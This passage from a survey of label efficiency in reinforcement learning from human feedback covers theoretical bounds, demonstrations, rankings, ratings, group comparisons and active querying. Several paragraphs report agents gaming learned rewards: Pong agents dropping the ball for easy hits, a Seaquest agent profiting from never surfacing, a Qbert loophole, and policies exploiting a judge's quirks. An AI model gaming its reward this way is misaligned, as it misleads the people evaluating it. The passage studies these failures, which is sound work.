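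Luo and colleagues prove a bound for deep networks that does shrink with more labels, without assuming a linear reward, but at a much slower rate. In their theorem, *d* is the size of the network's input, and the true reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of it. If that function is smooth to the second degree (roughly, its slope changes gradually) and preferences are as clear as possible, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many labels when the input has 4 dimensions and about 4,000 times as many when it has 20. With 28,224 dimensions, it would take more labels than anyone could collect.

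Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents still learned from 5,500 labels, so the rewards in those games must be far simpler than the theorem's worst case. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language, where the features of meaningful text usually occupy only a small part of the available space. The number of dimensions actually in use, sometimes called the effective dimension, probably determines how many labels a deep network needs. Neither theorem provides a way to measure it before training.

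### Labels in the right places

In the square-root formula, Zhu and colleagues measure error only along the directions in which the compared responses differed. If no pair differed in some feature, the comparisons contain no evidence about its weight, and the error in that weight can be large even when the formula gives a small error. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that comparisons often fail to cover every feature in practice, so the true weights cannot be identified exactly.

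Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which this ruins the policy. Four responses differ in two features, the first of which lowers the true reward by 1 while the second raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Has the first feature | Has the second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of the *n* comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. A and B differ only in the second feature, so its weight becomes very accurate. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first feature, and under the Bradley–Terry model that answer is wrong about 27% of the time. When it is wrong, the fitted reward treats this harmful feature as a good one, and the policy picks A or B over D, for a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays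 above 0.1 however many times people compare A with B.

They analyse a remedy called pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from each response's score. The penalty is larger when the comparisons give less information about that response's features. The single answer about the first feature then has little effect, the policy chooses D, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. They connect the plain method's failure to overoptimization, in which a policy trained hard against a reward model keeps scoring higher while its true quality falls. Developers already use a rough form of pessimism when they penalize a policy for moving away from its starting model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

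Pessimism still needs comparisons that cover the behaviour of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues express this as a coverage factor Λ, which grows as the comparisons reveal less about that behaviour. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can bring the loss below a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Either doubling Λ or quadrupling *d* quadruples the number of labels required. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that coverage and model complexity also multiply each other in nearly every bound of this kind in reinforcement learning theory.

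When Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected all the labels for Pong at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels were synthetic and free of errors, but they described the play of an untrained policy, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculated how much online feedback reduces the number of comparisons needed. They studied direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and assumed linear features and Bradley–Terry answers. They measured coverage as the ratio of a feature's variation in the ideal policy's responses to its variation in the responses that people see. This ratio can be very large. If the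 starting policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 random pairs will contain about ten examples of it.

If people label only responses from the starting policy, the number of labels needed in the worst case is this ratio divided by the square of the permitted error. With a ratio of 1,000 and a permitted error of 0.1, that is 100,000 labels, ignoring constants. If people instead label new responses after each update, the same formulas give about 5,000, because each update makes useful responses more common in the next batch. The first batch still needs roughly 1,000 labels, since its responses can come only from the starting policy.

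Kim and colleagues also conclude that labels are most useful early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs precision. The 2017 schedule reduced the rate of labeling as training went on, so it matches their conclusion about early labels but not about late ones.

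## How many labels do demonstrations and richer kinds of feedback save?

An untrained policy acts at random, so the first clips that people judge contain little of the behaviour they want. In some games the clips hardly improve with training, because the agent never happens to play well. A person who plays well can show it what to do. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz and five colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, measured how many human judgments these demonstrations replace.

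### An expert plays first

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games, six from the 2017 experiments and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) that agents rarely learn by exploring on their own. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine rounds of each of the nine games.

The policy first trains on the expert's recordings until it rates the expert's move above the alternatives by a set margin. It then plays by itself, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and the policy trains on the recordings again with scores from the reward model. The usual loop of acting, comparing and training then runs for 50 million steps. The expert's moves stay in the policy's training data throughout, so it keeps imitating them.

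In some runs, the software also made labels without asking anyone. It paired each clip from the policy's early play with a random clip from the recordings and marked the expert's clip as better. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels.

The researchers tested a full budget of 6,800 labels, as well as a half, a quarter and a sixth of it. Most runs used synthetic labels, and contractors labelled the rest, at the full and half budgets only. Ibarz and colleagues measure human effort in hours, counting 750 labels as one hour and adding the time spent playing. Labelling the full budget therefore takes about nine hours, while the recorded play for a single game lasted 12 to 84 minutes.

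| Game | Expert's playing time | Effect of adding demonstrations | Human labels compared with synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 43 minutes | Not significant | Better |
| Breakout | 12 minutes | Not significant | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | Harmful | Similar |
| Hero | 37 minutes | Large gain | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | No progress without them | Clearly worse |
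| Pong | 20 minutes | Not significant | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | No progress without them | Similar |
| Qbert | 84 minutes | Large gain | Similar |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | Not significant, possibly harmful | Similar |

### Half the human time, on average

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. To compare games, they scaled each game's scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result in any of their runs got 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 requested labels, the lowest score across the nine games was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

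Demonstrations save time as well as labels, because 3,400 fewer labels save about four and a half hours and the longest set of recordings took less than an hour and a half. This calculation leaves out the time the tester spent learning the games and counts an hour of expert play the same as an hour of a contractor's judging.

The figure of half is an average over games with very different results. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress however many labels they were given. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better with 1,133 labels than agents without them did with 6,800, so demonstrations cut the number of labels needed by at least a factor of six. On the five games where demonstrations made no significant difference or did harm, they saved few or no labels.

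### Better places to judge, and more information

Demonstrations can save labels by leading the agent to situations worth judging. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring any points. If an agent never gets across, almost every pair of its clips is a tie at zero points, and more labels only bring more ties. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in both Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An agent that imitates an expert's demonstrations gets far enough for its clips to differ.

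Demonstrations also carry more information than comparisons do. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, which fits the earlier ceiling of 0.71 bits per label. A player picks one of 18 actions fifteen times a second, so an hour of play could carry up to about 225,000 bits. The true figure is far lower because most moves are predictable from the ones before, and much of the information is about how to play rather than what the player wants.

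The results suggest that the recordings helped more by getting the agents into better situations than by giving them information. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single round, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. If the agents had mainly lacked information, the extra recordings should have kept helping. The automatic labels helped only on the three games that are hard to explore. Asking for comparisons between two of the expert's own clips changed nothing.

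### When the expert or the judge misleads the agent

On Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points, and every trained agent beat that. Agents with the full label budget scored about 1,600 without demonstrations but only 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels, because they were imitating a weaker player. When the researchers phased out the imitation training, scores rose on Enduro but fell on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never used the strongest strategy, sending the ball through a gap to bounce around behind the bricks.

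Private Eye had the opposite problem. Plain imitation worked well there, and adding comparisons did serious damage unless the automatic labels were included too.

Contractors' labels did worse than synthetic ones on three games, partly because the contractors' preferences differed from the games' scoring. On Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. On Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the game doesn't have, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped it in repetitive movements. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which made little difference on most games but greatly reduced performance on Montezuma's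 Revenge. More labels don't necessarily fix a mismatch between the contractors' goals and the game's, although on Pong using all the human labels worked significantly better than using half of them.

Comparisons have a further weakness, which shows up on Seaquest. Agents with the same demonstrations scored 12,400 when they trained on the true reward and 500 when they trained on a reward model. In this game, a submarine earns points by shooting enemies and by bringing rescued divers to the surface. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat one worth 10, and the label is the same. The reward model can learn the difference in size only if it happens to see pairs that link the two through intermediate values. (The researchers also blame their removal of the signal that a game has ended, which let the agent profit from never surfacing.)

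### Ranking whole performances

People can often rank performances that they could not improve on. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that uses such rankings to train agents that outplay their demonstrators. T-REX takes a small set of complete performances ranked from worst to best. Ranking twelve performances gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairwise comparisons, but many of them follow from the others. Twelve items can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so the ranking carries at most 29 bits of information.

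For most Atari games, the software expanded the 66 comparisons into a larger training set by cutting 6,000 pairs of short clips from the twelve performances and labelling each pair according to which performance ranked higher. Some of these labels are wrong, because the clip from the worse game can show better play. The software also took the better game's clip from the same point in play as the other clip or later, which encourages the reward model to give higher scores as the game progresses. The reward model trained on these pairs once, and nobody gave feedback while the policy trained.

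T-REX policies beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score on four, but they scored zero on Hero.

T-REX used 66 comparisons, which Brown and colleagues set against the 3,400 labels that they say Ibarz and colleagues' agents used. But the scores they quote for those agents match the ones that Ibarz and colleagues report for the full budget of 6,800 labels, so T-REX used about a hundredth as many. It scored higher on three of the seven games that both groups tried and lower on the other four, including Hero, where Ibarz and colleagues' agent reached 35,000. Beating the best demonstration was easier for T-REX because its demonstrations were far worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations were 38 times better on average.

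In the main T-REX experiment, a program ranked recordings of a partly trained agent by the game's true score, so no person ranked them. In a separate test, crowd workers compared the same recordings. Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and kept the majority answer, so 66 comparisons took at least 396 answers. Between 59% and 88% of the resulting labels agreed with the true score, depending on the game. Policies trained on these labels still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games, but on Enduro the labels were too inaccurate for the agent to learn.

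For each of those answers, a person had to watch videos of two performances instead of two 1.7-second clips. Brown and colleagues don't report how long this took. If each video lasted two minutes and each pair played side by side, 396 answers would take about 13 hours, more than the nine hours for 6,800 clip comparisons. One trustworthy judge could watch all twelve videos in 24 minutes and then rank them. The hundredfold reduction in labels could therefore save a lot of human time or none, depending on how long the videos are and how many people have to check each one.

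Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the human ranking. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations. It then makes this policy play with more and more random moves and ranks less random play higher. On Atari, ten demonstrations yielded 100 ranked performances at five noise levels. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. Their huge score on Qbert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. D-REX uses no labels, but its demonstrations also came from partly trained agents, so the experiment does not show how many hours a person would need.

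Brown, Goo and Niekum also offer a theory of why so few rankings can be enough. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and prove that each random comparison halves the remaining volume of possible weights, so seven comparisons rule out 99% of the original volume. But with 512 weights, cutting the volume by 99% narrows the range of each weight by less than 1% if the volume shrinks evenly in every direction.

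*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions the assumption that more randomness always makes performance worse, since this may not hold in more complex tasks. It also warns that T-REX and D-REX both freeze the reward model before training the policy.

### Rating one clip at a time

Rating each clip with a label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" can show that both clips in a pair are bad, which a comparison can't, and the person needs to watch only one clip per rating.

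In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) timed twenty participants, who gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, or 4.3 seconds for a rating and 6.9 for a comparison. On the Cheetah robot, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because the two clips often looked alike. Ratings were quicker overall because people watched one clip instead of two, though comparing took less time per clip, at about 3.4 seconds. A rating on a five-point scale could also carry up to 2.3 bits, against one for a comparison, if people used the whole scale evenly and without error.

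People use rating scales differently, which makes it harder to turn ratings into a reward model. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) therefore introduces a method, R4, that uses only the order of the ratings and needs no fixed boundary between "neutral" and "good". R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and penalizes the squared gap between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

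On six simulated robot tasks, Kharyal and colleagues gave R4 and three comparison-based methods the same number of labels. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three tasks and reached a higher final performance on four. R4 also used half as many clips, because each comparison covers two. All the labels were synthetic, though, and a program rates clips more consistently than people do.

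Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to give 100 ratings per task on one or two tasks. The participants chose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 levels, and some used certain levels only once. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, but reported a low workload of about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7. R4 learned more from their ratings than White and colleagues' method did. The study didn't collect human comparisons, so it doesn't show that people need fewer hours to reach the same performance with ratings than with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also found that people are less consistent when they score clips than when they compare them, which could cancel out some of the time saved.

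### Comparing groups of clips

One answer can also cover many clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sorts up to about 200 clips into groups of similar behaviour. The user picks two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and chooses the better group. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software records eight labels, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Recording every possible pair, 40 in this example, often left the policy stuck with poor behaviour.

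Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this group tool and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach the Hopper robot to move right. They produced 86.7% more labels with the group tool and made slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%). The average final reward was 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with the pairwise one, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant.

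Kompatscher and colleagues then used simulated judges on six tasks to test whether the advantage came from the number of labels or their quality. When every method got the same number of labels, group comparisons chosen by the software did significantly worse than ordinary pairs, probably because the labels from a single answer are largely redundant. Groups that the simulated judge picked by exploring the clips did best, though their lead over ordinary pairs could have been chance. Group comparison mainly saves human time, and each label is less useful unless the person chooses the groups well.

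The time saved also varies. The researchers taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 labels in 34 minutes, or two seconds per label. They took 3.5 seconds per label to teach a second robot to stand up and 3.9 to teach a third to do the splits, no faster than the contractors who compared single pairs in 2017. Participants also found the group tool harder to use, and one said it was more mentally demanding. Their sessions were too short to show whether anyone could keep up the pace for the nine hours that 6,800 Atari labels would take.

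## Does choosing which comparisons to ask for save labels?

Ratings, rankings and group comparisons get more from a person's time by asking for a different kind of answer. Active querying still asks for ordinary comparisons, but software chooses the pairs whose answers should improve the reward model most. In the simplest cases, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on speed and smoothness, with an unknown weight *w* between 0 and 1 on speed and 1 − *w* on smoothness. A person compares two clips, the first 1 − *x* units faster and the second *x* units smoother. The first earns *w*(1 − *x*) more from speed and the second earns (1 − *w*)*x* more from smoothness, so the person prefers the first exactly when *w* is greater than *x*. Each answer therefore shows whether *w* is above or below *x*, and the software can set *x* by choosing the clips.

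The efficient method is bisection. The first question uses *x* = 0.5. If the person prefers the faster clip, the weight is above 0.5 and the next question uses 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024. If the software picks *x* at random instead, the range remaining after *n* answers is the gap between the closest values tried on either side of the weight, which is about 2/*n* on average. Narrowing the range to 1/1,000 then takes about 2,000 answers. Narrowing it to one part in a million takes about two million answers with random questions, compared with 20 with bisection.

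### Noise and many weights

Human error reduces this advantage. If people misclick on 5% of all pairs, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits, so ten halvings take at least 14 answers. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a worse problem. As bisection brings *x* close to *w*, the two clips become almost equally good, so people answer almost at random.

Let *K* be a scale that turns differences in *w* into reward, so that a person prefers the faster clip with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*K*(*w* − *x*))). Even with the best possible questions, the typical error after *n* answers is about

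$$\frac{2}{K\sqrt{n}}$$

which is the square-root law again. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and *K* is 20, so that the two clips in a random question differ by up to 10 points. Learning *w* to within 0.001 takes about 10,000 well-chosen answers or 50,000 random ones. The saving is fivefold, and it stays fivefold however precise the estimate has to be. If *K* is 2, no two clips differ by more than one point. Nearly every question is then a close call, and random questions need only 8% more answers than the best ones.

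For a fixed number of labels, choosing the questions helps less when the reward has many weights, because each weight gets fewer questions. Ten error-free questions about a single weight narrow it to a thousandth of its range if each question halves what remains, and to about a sixth on average if the questions are random. With only one question per weight, halving leaves half the range and a random question leaves two-thirds on average, so there is little to gain. 5,500 labels allow about eleven questions per weight when the reward has 512 weights, and one when it has 5,500.

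### Picking pairs by disagreement

Bisection works because the software can keep track of which weights are still possible. A deep network has too many weights for that, so researchers train several reward models and use the differences between their predictions as a rough sign of what the labels have not yet determined.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons using their ensemble of three reward models, which tended to agree where the labels determined the answer and could differ elsewhere. They cut ten times as many pairs of clips from the policy's play as people would judge. Each model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in a pair, and they kept the tenth of the pairs on which the three predictions had the highest variance. An Atari run with 5,500 labels would therefore consider about 55,000 pairs.

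Variance separates pairs on which the models disagree from pairs they all predict to be close. If three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11, and any answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero, because they agree that the clips are equally good and either answer is equally likely. Entropy sampling, a simpler method, uses one model and picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

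Random pairs did better than this method on some of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called the method a "crude approximation". They would have preferred to choose questions by how much the answers were expected to improve the result, but left that to later work. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues reported that choosing pairs by the ensemble's uncertainty was no better than random choice on Atari and slowed the reward model's updates. They used random pairs instead, so the labels they saved with demonstrations owed nothing to active querying. Three networks trained on mostly the same few thousand labels probably give a poor estimate of uncertainty.

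The method did better on a simulated four-legged robot. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared ways of picking pairs in *B-Pref*, with ten runs for each and programs as the judges. Robots trained on pairs with high disagreement or high entropy did better than those trained on random pairs. Pairs chosen to cover as many different behaviours as possible did no better than random ones and took longer to select. When the judging program called ties on clips of similar reward, the uncertain pairs produced more ties, but the robots still learned more from them. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) later used disagreement sampling in all its experiments because that method had reliably produced the best policies.

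Lee, Smith and colleagues also varied when they asked for comparisons. They tested a constant rate of questions, a rate that fell during training, as in the 2017 work, and a rate that rose. With the same total number of labels, neither the falling nor the rising rate gave a big gain in most tasks.

### Clips from an outdated policy

Choosing comparisons carefully often works barely better than choosing them at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this happens because the reward model may be most uncertain about behaviour that no longer matters. Many robot-training methods store the agent's experience in a large buffer and draw the pairs that people compare from all of it. The reward models' predictions may differ sharply on a clip from early training, but a comparison involving that clip does little to improve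 a policy that no longer behaves that way.

Hu and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square as quickly as possible, using either random pairs of clips or high-disagreement pairs. At each stage of training, both methods mostly chose clips from places the policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when pairs came only from its most recent experience. On walking and running tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from all the agent's stored experience instead made performance worse.

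The fix is a small change that mainly shrinks the buffer from which the software draws pairs. It makes the reward model less accurate everywhere else, which is acceptable only while people keep answering questions.

*LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots on the preferences of several teachers who may disagree, compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large and found that the uncertain pairs gave a modest gain. The amount of behaviour shown in each question made a bigger difference, though longer clips also take longer to judge.

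### Choosing responses from a language model

For a language model, each comparison needs a prompt as well as two responses, so the choice of prompt matters too. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that a learner who picks prompts at random can end up with a policy that falls short of the best one by a fixed amount. The proof constructs a worst case and uses the chance that random draws miss one particular prompt, which is (1 − 1/*N*)^*T* for *N* prompts and *T* draws, or 37% for 1,000 draws from 1,000 prompts. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a problem-specific bound on the number of labels and a simple rule that repeatedly asks about uncertain pairs.

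The first large test on language models changed only the responses. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, drew prompts at random from a public set of requests for help. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each, and one of four rules picked the two that a judge would compare:

- Passive exploration picked two responses at random.
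- Boltzmann exploration favoured the responses that the reward model scored highest.
- Infomax picked the pair on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagreed most.
- Double Thompson sampling picked one of the ten models at random and took its favourite response, then did the same again until it had a different second response.

The last rule compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best. Infomax may use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response is.

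Gemini Nano was not trained on the labels. To measure progress, the researchers had it write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, selected the response the reward model scored highest, and estimated how often a judge would prefer that response to an ordinary one from Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, reaching with about 3,000 labels a level that took passive exploration 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

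The researchers simulated the human judge with a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro. They trained it on real human comparisons, and it predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly. They drew each answer at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the simulated judge gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average. If the errors were spread evenly, the error rate would be about 26% and each label would carry at most 0.18 bits of information. The tenfold saving therefore occurred despite heavy label noise.

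One prompt from the evaluation set shows how the uncertainty estimates helped. The judge preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. With Boltzmann exploration, the reward model favoured the wrong response after 40,000 labels. With double Thompson sampling, it also favoured the wrong response at times, but the ensemble still gave the better one a chance, so the software could keep asking for comparisons until the estimate recovered.

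### Under 20,000 labels against 200,000

Two years later, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers trained the language model as well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained to follow instructions. The team tested four algorithms using 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt.

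| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When the policy trains | Which two responses the judge compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Two at random |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest retraining | From the start again after every 25,600 labels | Two at random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of 16 |
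| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair out of 16 |

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which was an obstacle to continuous training. The policy update pushes a response's probability up or down in proportion to *p* − ½, where *p* is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the other response. Each pair is used in both orders, so if *p* is 0.7 for the better response, that response gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change the two pushes to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but reduced performance.

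To choose the pairs, the researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each member adds two corrections to the basic score, one from a network with fixed random weights and one from a network trained on the labels. The random corrections keep the members' scores apart where there are few labels, but where there are plenty, the trained corrections can learn to offset them and the scores converge. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

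Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the software calculates how much the predicted winner varies across the 100 members, and it sends the judge the pair with the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer in different words. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so a judge's choice between them would be more informative.

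This is the infomax rule that had fallen behind in 2024. It probably did better this time partly because the candidates came from a policy that kept improving, so fewer labels went to poor responses that the reward model already scored low. Hu and colleagues' remedy for robots has the same effect.

Asghari and colleagues found that the information-directed algorithm reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline training did with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

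### Online training or better questions?

The tenfold saving has at least two sources, because the offline algorithm differs from the best one both in when the policy trains and in how the software picks pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of how the software picks pairs, because they otherwise work in nearly the same way. The information-directed algorithm also has a slightly more complex scoring layer, but that didn't help the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided questions each bring enormous gains. They plot the win rates of all four algorithms but give a multiple only for the combined gain.

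Online training could account for much of the gain. In the worked example from Kim and colleagues' theory, labelling new responses after each update cut the requirement from 100,000 labels to about 5,000 without any choice of pairs. That was a worst case for offline training, but it shows that a tenfold gain is possible without choosing which pairs to label. The periodic algorithm is little help in separating the effect of online training from that of choosing pairs at 20,000 labels, because it first retrains after 25,600 and is identical to offline training until then.

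The online algorithm also needed the nudge and a separate reward model. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the comparisons, the results were only somewhat better than offline training. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from how well the online algorithm was built. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, although that work includes the 2024 experiments, for which the researchers reported a tenfold gain.

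### A simulated person and an extrapolated curve

A reward model again answered all the questions in place of people. This one was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and its answers exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that the reward model being trained assumes. Real labellers can misread a long response, get tired, or disagree about what counts as good in ways the formula doesn't describe. The researchers chose a judge much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be complex, but this addresses only part of the problem.

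The same judge scored the results. A policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the judge, such as a bias toward confident answers, would win more often without people liking its answers more. The measured saving is therefore in the labels needed to score well with that judge.

The paper's most striking number is a thousandfold gain at one million labels, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

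$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and *a* and *b* are constants that they fitted separately for the two algorithms. The win rate is one half when *n* equals *a*, and it rises toward 1 as labels accumulate. If the efficient algorithm has a larger *b*, its advantage keeps growing. The two published comparisons, 20,000 labels against 200,000 and one million against one billion, imply that its *b* is about 2.2 times as large.

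The multiple is valid only if the offline curve holds out to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. If offline training levels off before it matches the efficient algorithm, no number of labels will make it match, and the multiple is meaningless. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that every algorithm's win rate seemed to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The efficient algorithm's result at one million labels is also an extrapolation, because the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts.

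### Where random pairs hold their own

Other recent experiments found much smaller gains from choosing pairs. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online direct preference optimization in both arms, and changed only how they selected comparisons. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. AI judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5 supplied the labels.

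Active selection didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs little steering and that its own current responses are already good training material. Active selection did help in one fragile case, when a 2-billion-parameter model was trained to avoid harmful answers. Random pairs sometimes severely damaged the model's general abilities, lowering standard benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average with one judge, while actively chosen pairs left those abilities intact. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which doesn't use an ensemble, so their result doesn't directly contradict Asghari and colleagues.

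*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine rules for choosing which two responses to compare, all on the same 60,000 or so prompts. For each prompt, 30 open models supplied candidate responses, and a large language model judged the chosen pair. The researchers used each set of labels both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a new reward model. The table gives the benchmark improvement over the starting model for each use. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.008 in the first column of numbers and 0.02 in the second could be chance.

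| Rule | Pair it picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

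Double Thompson sampling, which performed best in 2024, did worse than random choice on both measures. It compares two strong responses, and Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs are poor for fine-tuning because they show the model little contrast between good and bad. In 2024 the reward model was instead used to pick the best of 100 responses from one model, which depends on telling good responses from slightly better ones.

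The two rules that seek a large gap saved many labels for fine-tuning. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. Random pairs already worked well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the diversity of those pairs.

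Oh and colleagues' method also looked for large gaps and gained nothing, but its candidates all came from one policy. Candidates from 30 models of very different sizes have much larger gaps between them.

Results also conflict on when active querying helps. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains when labels are scarce, because many random comparisons are then redundant. But Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. found that the advantage of active querying grows with the number of labels.

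### Questions that people find hard

A chosen question may take people more time and effort to answer than a random one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that questions selected only for their information can be hard to answer, for instance when the software pairs a very bad clip with an irrelevant one. White and colleagues' participants were slowest on clips that looked alike, so methods that favour close pairs, such as entropy sampling, will tend to slow people down. If chosen pairs take twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels is only a fivefold saving in hours. People may also have to wait while the software updates its models and looks for the next question. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels means more than 300 pauses.

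Developers can choose who answers a comparison as well as which comparison to ask for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that pick the annotator whose expertise should be most useful for a given comparison, and one that selects conversations and annotators together. One answer from labellers who err 5% of the time is worth about two from labellers who err 16% of the time, so sending a hard question to a careful expert can save labels even when the software picks questions at random.

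## How far did unsupervised pretraining cut the labels needed for simulated robots?

An expert's recordings can give people better clips to judge early in training, but somebody has to make the recordings. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used unsupervised pretraining, so the robot practises moving in varied ways before anyone judges it.

### Practice before the first question

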